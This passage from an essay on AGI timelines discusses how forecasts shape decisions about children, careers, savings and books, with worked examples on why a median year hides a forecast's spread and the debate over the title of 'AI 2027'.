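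Another argument is that a child is a "freeroll", a bet that can win but can't lose. If AI goes well, having children is great, and if it kills everyone, it makes no difference whether you had them. Someone pointed out in reply that the parents would spend their remaining years dreading their child's death as well as their own, and that the child might not want to die either. The argument also leaves out what parents give up in the meantime. By the same reasoning, everyone should save for retirement whatever their timelines, since savings are useful if the world survives and irrelevant if it doesn't. That reasoning fails because people could have spent the money on something today.

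Parents make much of their sacrifice of sleep, money and time early, and some commenters advised working out when the rewards would outweigh it. If each of the first three years takes away as much happiness as each later year adds, parents break even after six years, so by this reasoning someone who expects the world to end in five should wait. One mother had reasoned in roughly this way before having her first child. A month after the birth, she suddenly felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. She was expecting her second child when she wrote about this.

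For people who work on AI safety, children also take time away from the work. One commenter had decided against a second child after raising their probability of AGI by 2040 from 30% to more than 70%, and said that a big part of the question was whether a child would get in the way of reducing the risk. Wise accepts that some people will feel entitled to make large personal decisions as they like, and that others will care more about the work. She doesn't really believe the theories that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers. But she thinks it would be corrosive for a field to treat giving up children as a sign of dedication. Under such a norm, childlessness would become a sign of belonging, and people would give up far more for it than they do by naming an early year.

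Another option is to wait before having children. One commenter, who believes that nobody should create a life under present human conditions, had been advising people since 2012 to hold off until they knew more about what was coming. This commenter thought that, with superintelligence expected within five years, there was not much longer to wait. But someone who followed that advice in 2012 has now waited 14 years. People can catch up on missed savings to some extent, but fertility declines. One reader asked what to do if waiting several years isn't possible. Another forum user and their wife put plans for a second child on hold indefinitely when the user's timelines became much shorter in 2020, though both really wanted one.

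Some commenters suspected that mood and imitation explained much of the worry. One compared it to the worry of people who forgo children because of climate change, and thought members of online communities were catching distress from one another. Another said that people who took their timelines from Yudkowsky, or from people who copy him, needed a better way of forming beliefs. Repeating someone else's timeline in small talk does little harm, but it matters more when a person relies on it to decide whether to have a child.

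### Quitting to work on AI

People who had followed Yuan's reasoning about retirement would have struggled to follow Andrew Critch's career advice from the same year, because it required savings. Critch, founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, told people with three years of living costs in the bank to quit their jobs, study AI full-time, work out what needed doing and do it. Raemon (2018) wrote up the advice in *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)* after several conversations with him.

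Critch's reason was that too few people understood both the technical side of AI and the politics between organisations, so he could not hand over the work he had no time to finish. He doubted that anyone could learn both in spare half-hours. He also thought there might be only ten years left, which made it sensible to spend money to save time, by taking cabs or paying for an assistant.

The advice called for enough savings to live comfortably for three years, although learning enough might take only six months to two years. The extra savings would let people finish learning before they began to worry about money. The plan suited people who could direct their own work and were not already doing something comparably important.

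Raemon found the advice a little extreme, but thought that people who expect the world to end or change forever in their lifetimes perhaps ought to do things that feel extreme. Since 2016, Raemon's timelines had shortened from between 25 and 100 years to ten being plausible and thirty quite likely. A "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of that change came from what smart people seemed to think, and those people might have been copying one another. Raemon was therefore asking readers to consider quitting their jobs based partly on opinions that might not have been formed independently. Raemon does say in the post that readers should study the subject for themselves first, which would help with that problem.

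After three increasingly miserable years of feeling that the world was burning, Raemon warned that people need to pace themselves over ten or twenty years. *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a post about burnout among Bay Area rationalists, describes how its author cried at night over the future and decided to drop out of Stanford after about a year of taking AI risk seriously.

More students have left since, including Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and dropped out because she was afraid that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and doesn't plan to go back, according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, which draws on a 2025 Forbes report. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate quoted in the same article, argues that if AI is going to automate your career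 by the end of the decade, each year at college is a year subtracted from a short career. He expected full automation of the economy in perhaps five or six years, so a student with three years of study left would spend at least half of the remaining time in college.

That argument leaves out that a degree might make the remaining years more useful, and that it is valuable insurance if Jurković is wrong. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* advises people to think mainly about how well a particular PhD suits them, since finding the right path can easily matter more than matching it to a median forecast year.

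Jacob Coxon gave up more than most when he left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*). In his resignation post he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He left as much because of what the company might do as because of short timelines. His equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, made the loss easier to bear, but he still lost money immediately, unlike someone who stops contributing to a pension.

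### Is there time to write a book?

The philosopher Toby Ord worried when he began *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, that AGI might come too soon for it to matter. It didn't, and readers now tell him that the book brought them into the field. Afterwards he assumed it was too late to write another. In 2026 he worked out why that was probably a mistake. He estimated that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the writing, the publisher's delays and a year or more for people to read it. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. If the book is worthless in that case and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is

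(1 − 0.2) × full value = 80% of full value

A discount of a fifth rarely changes which project is best, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for timelines. He has the same hopes for new organisations, research fields and PhDs. His examples are all projects that succeeded, such as Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009. Its members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined.

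Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but thought most people should focus on short timelines. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, so each person's work matters more. A world that resembles the present one is also easier to plan for, and he thought the danger was greater if AI came soon. He expected work that assumes AI will come early to remain useful if it comes late, while work that assumes a late arrival tends to transfer less well. His own forecast was shorter than Ord's, and he gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years.

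Some invented numbers show what they disagree about. Call the book worth 1 if AI comes late and 0 if it comes within five years. Suppose that urgent safety work is worth 3 if AI comes soon and 0.25 if it comes late. With Ord's 1 in 5 chance,

book: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
urgent work: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8

and the two are tied. If the urgent work transfers better, and is worth 0.5 in the late case, it wins by 1.0 to 0.8. If the chance of an early arrival is 50% instead, it wins by more than three to one even with the poorer transfer. (Greenblatt's own 50% is for a different milestone from Ord's.) Ord's 80% is correct as far as it goes, but it tells a writer only how much the book loses, and the writer also needs to know what else they could do with the five years.

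Greenblatt's claim about leverage is disputed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher Leverage* argues that believing in short timelines does not automatically make work on them the better choice. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours acted in line with Greenblatt's view in 2025 by shifting its focus towards AI, while admitting that this was a bet it might lose. It suggested that people considering a similar move ask whether their actions matched their best-guess timelines.

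### How many people act on their timelines?

No survey seems to have counted the people who leave degrees, quit jobs or stop saving because of their timelines. Reporters look for striking cases, and people who have changed nothing have little reason to post about it.

One LessWrong user who has watched younger members ask for career advice thinks it is fairly rare for people to base decisions on their timelines. The user says very few people act on their convictions in life-changing ways unless they also gain money, status, power or community by doing so. A student who leaves university for a job at an AI safety nonprofit may well gain a community, which makes it hard to tell how much the forecast contributed to the decision, even if the student's fear is sincere.

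In a February 2025 EA Forum post, *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, CyrilB (2025) quoted a claim that everyone we love might die pretty soon and asked whether readers were living as if they believed it. One commenter asked what that would look like. For many people it might look ordinary. Someone with Ord's forecast could think hard about AI and then pay into a pension, have a child and spend five years on a book, and a neighbour who had never heard of AGI might be doing the same.

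## What a single median year leaves out

Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone asks Maya and Leo for their timelines, and both answer "2032". Each gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within six years. Suppose also that each person's waiting time is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so a wait of more than twice the median is exactly as likely as a wait of less than half of it. They differ only in the spread of that curve, σ, which is 0.5 for Maya and 1.2 for Leo. Then

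chance of arrival within t years = Φ(ln(t / 6) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| | Maya (σ = 0.5) | Leo (σ = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2032 | 2032 |
| Most likely year | 2030 | 2027 |
| Chance of arrival within 2 years | 1.4% | 18% |
| Chance of a wait of more than 20 years | 0.8% | 16% |
| 80% interval | 2029 to 2037 | 2027 to 2053 |

Leo has good reason to prepare both for AGI before 2028 and for a whole career without it, while Maya can almost ignore both possibilities. A guest who hears only their shared median, 2032, will think their forecasts are the same.

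### The case for broad timelines

Published forecasts tend to look more like Leo's than Maya's, and Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that they should. Well-informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will come. Anyone who gives a narrow range must think the people who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, but among equals they are about half the time. Experts also give wide ranges when they show a whole distribution.

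Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for short timelines. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divided the forecast by American presidential terms, which gave 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones. (Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier.) Ord imagines a clever policymaker who understands this spread and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will arrive. Ord admits that this understates how informative the forecast is, but thinks it is a much better summary than "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

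Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He gave the same median in July in Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), and said the best short answer to the question is "We don't know".

Kokotajlo thought the next presidential term was the most likely, but a planner who prepared only for that term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared. Ord compares the problem to a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts soon, and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava. The mayor can't just rely on whichever expert is most convenient. One reader of the essay found all this obvious, but had often heard good rationalists talk as though the median were the whole estimate.

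Single dates can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says that it will more likely take 10 or 20. Both statements are consistent with Ord's forecast. Comparing medians can also mislead readers about who is more worried about the next few years. Maya's median is six years earlier than Ord's, but she gives an 8% chance of arrival within three years, while he gives 10%.

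Ord's last argument is that naming a single year can hurt forecasters' reputations. Academics may mean a median when they name a year, but he thinks most listeners take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". If the year passes without the predicted event, people may dismiss everyone associated with the forecast.

Disagreement among experts can be a poor guide to how wide a forecast should be. Experts who copy one another disagree less than they would if they worked alone. Experts may also disagree because they are forecasting different events. The right width also changes with the evidence. A forecaster who found the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update convincing should have narrowed a range chosen in March.

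Ord's milestone is vague too. He means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that has doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable as another example of such a threshold. Commenters objected that these events might happen years apart. One thought AI might be able to take over only years after it had put half of humanity out of work. Another replied that AI good enough to replace that many people would also speed up research so much that the gap would be short.

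Ord accepts that the definition is loose, but says a precise one would make the question less useful. If he forecast when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, he would have to worry about the last 1%, which might stay with people for legal reasons, and he would still have to work out how that date related to the deadline for making AI safe. One reader pointed out that historians manage with fuzzy boundaries. They date the end of the Middle Ages to the fall of Constantinople in 1453, the Gutenberg Bible in 1455, Columbus in 1492 or Luther in 1517, and these dates average about 1480. But historians choose their dates after the events, and a forecaster who did the same could never be wrong.

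### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

Ord expected the best-known scenario in the field to have this problem. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI company that automates its own research and soon builds superintelligence. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group wrote its first draft in early 2024. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was later still. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the date because Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

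Detailed stories tend to run ahead of their authors' medians anyway. An EA Forum user compared them to project plans. If you list the steps, the project seems to take four months, but you would be wise to allow six, because something will probably go wrong. No single delay is likely enough to go into the plan. Lifland described a similar difficulty in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. If some startling event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the likeliest version of every month leaves it out. Yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is

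1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

In January 2026 a Guardian story, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that Kokotajlo had rolled back his timeline. TechCentral.ie wrote that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "rather than in 2027". Kokotajlo and his colleagues complained that several papers had compared their old mode with a new median. Leo's mode is 2027 and his median is 2032, so a reporter who made the same mistake with his forecast would announce a five-year delay even though Leo hadn't changed his mind.

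Some publications also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. The group's forecasting site showed Lifland's numbers by default. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later during 2025, so the headlines were right about the direction. The group wrote to the publications, but only one replied, and it denied any error.

Subtracting one median from another can also mislead readers. Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and AGI are three years apart, at 2032 and 2035, but in the podcast he put his median for the gap at about 15 months. When waiting times have long tails, the median of the total is usually longer than the sum of the medians. For example, if two consecutive stages each have a constant chance of finishing in any year and a median of 5 years, the median for both together is about 12 years.

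The authors defend the title by saying they never claimed to be sure of 2027. They stressed their uncertainty when they published, and in November 2025 added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been the mode and that their medians were somewhat later. One of them told a critic on the EA Forum that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles would do, as long as the authors were open about it. The critic still found the choice a bit disingenuous, and feared that if 2027 passed quietly the public would dismiss the authors as tech people who are always wrong. Another user answered that it can be prudent to warn people about a danger that may come much sooner than they expect, even when it probably won't.

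Kokotajlo has some regrets about the title "AI 2027". In the 2025 dispute about Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said he had shaken his head at a title that sacrificed credibility "come 2027" but hadn't thought it worth objecting. Kokotajlo replied that the group would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected. Kokotajlo's first two choices in the group's vote both contained 2027, and he now thinks only his third, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. Lifland said on the podcast that the title had made readers focus on the date more than the group anticipated.

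The harm to the authors' credibility hasn't happened yet, and may not. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. If the group's November forecast is right, the scenario's title could prove nearly correct.

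The scenario also reached readers outside Bay Area social circles. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Nobody can say how many of these readers would have opened a scenario without a year in its title. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, also has a year in its title, but this time it is the year until which the group wants to delay superintelligence.

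### Objections to asking for dates

Even a full distribution would not satisfy Pace, because it leaves out the reasons for the forecast. Two people could draw identical curves and disagree about what to do. One might expect AGI because companies are buying more chips, and want to restrict chips. The other might expect it to come from a new idea by a few researchers, and think chip controls are a waste of effort. In *A Sketch of Good Communication*, Pace says that such a match should not count as agreement. But if two very different models reach the same conclusion in many places, both are probably at least partly right.

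Pace would rather spend an hour or two learning how the other person sees the world before trying to change anyone's mind. This can lead to answers that averaging their two dates can't. Suppose one person expects slow progress because extra researchers of average ability don't add much, and the other points out that the best researchers sometimes make big leaps that everyone else can build on. The first person may accept this and end up with a date earlier than either began with.

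In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He worried that any probabilities he put into words would be stupider than his intuitions, and that thinking about timelines was bad for people's mental health. One reader explained the point with a game of Russian roulette, played every Thanksgiving with an unknown number of bullets. The reader argued that a player should spend their time escaping the game rather than calculating the year of their death, but conceded that the escape plan might depend on how long the player had.

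But people who refuse to name a year often imply one. A commenter in the 2025 dispute reminded Yudkowsky of a bet about 2030 and a tweet about children who would not live to see kindergarten, and inferred a median between 2028 and 2030. That inference may be unfair to him, but without a stated forecast, readers can only guess, and they can't check afterwards whether he was right.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen shares some of these worries but gives numbers anyway. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen complains that a probability hides useful models by mixing them with guesses. For example, the date of AGI depends partly on how many people will be doing original research in 15 years, and Benson-Tilsen has no idea how many that will be. Stated probabilities also encourage people to copy one another and to form shallow coalitions, in which "I think AGI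 comes soon" gets mixed up with "we're going to work together to prevent disaster". Benson-Tilsen calls the essay's own estimates "butt-numbers" and gives a median of about 2075.

Greenblatt partly addresses the copying problem by stating probabilities that are usually close to his independent impression, but this works only if listeners know he is doing it.

Even when a consensus is correct, funders who each act on it sensibly can together leave a gap. Benson-Tilsen imagines that everyone rightly thinks AGI will probably come within ten years. Each funder then supports the few projects that look best over ten years, and nobody funds the ones that would help in thirty.

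Elmore objects to the game-like feel of the talk and also argues that updates rarely change a good plan. Some people drop a project that might bring its best returns in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster one, which usually turns out to be worse. They act as though nothing after their median counts. Suppose Maya and Leo are each considering a project that would pay off at the start of 2034, two years after their shared median. Maya gives a 28% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then, and Leo gives 41%. If the project is good enough, either of them might reasonably start it.

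Elmore's demand for a pause makes sense on most timelines, but people in other jobs may need to know more. A government deciding whether to train safety inspectors for five years would plan differently if it expected AGI in two. One commenter agreed that people plan too much around a median, but argued that better forecasts would guide important decisions as well as persuade outsiders. Elmore replied that timelines cause panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. Another forum user thought the difference between five and seven years hardly matters for policy, because the same laws are needed either way.

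Medians are still useful because they are short and people can compare them across forecasters and over time, if the milestone stays the same. People can also score them, as Todd did with forecasts for shorter periods. But scoring medians alone would never distinguish Maya's forecast from Leo's. If AGI arrived during 2027, Leo would deserve more credit, because he gave that year 11% and Maya gave it only 1.4%. If it arrived during 2032, Maya would do better, because she gave that year 12% and Leo gave it 5%.

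### Other ways to answer

Instead of just "2032", a person could give three numbers: the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. Maya would say "2030, 2032, 2034" and Leo "2028, 2032, 2039", which would make the difference between their forecasts obvious. An EA Forum user suggested this format because American colleges report their students' SAT scores in a similar way, and teenagers and their parents manage to understand them. Another user thought that three numbers would confuse more than 90% of their friends. The quartiles also leave out the outer half of the forecast, including Leo's 16% chance of waiting more than 20 years. Adding the 5th and 95th percentiles would show that Leo's range extends to 2069, but few people at a party would remember five dates.

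For people who dislike statistics, Ord proposed saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The user who had asked for advice had been telling friends that it "could well be between 2030 and 2040", which most of them seemed to find pathetically vague. Ord's version is better because it treats the two dates differently. But "can't rule out" could describe Maya's 1.4% as easily as Leo's 18%, and most people would act on an 18% chance. Leo could give a one in four chance by late 2028 and a three in four chance by 2039, which takes no longer to say.

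The listener can also ask how the person reached the answer. Alexander has published reasons for different parts of his range. AI might need a kind of continuous learning that notes can't replace, or a shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow progress more than expected. He puts some probability after 2045 mostly in case he is fundamentally wrong about everything. A reader who disagrees with one of these reasons can see which dates should move.

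A listener who asks for reasons could learn something that percentiles don't show. Leo's range might be wide because he has thought carefully about several ways that progress could stall, or because three friends gave him very different dates and he couldn't choose between them. If he followed Clarke's advice and named the people he defers to, the listener could tell which. Asking for reasons does take longer than asking for a range, and people can make up good reasons for a year they heard from a friend.
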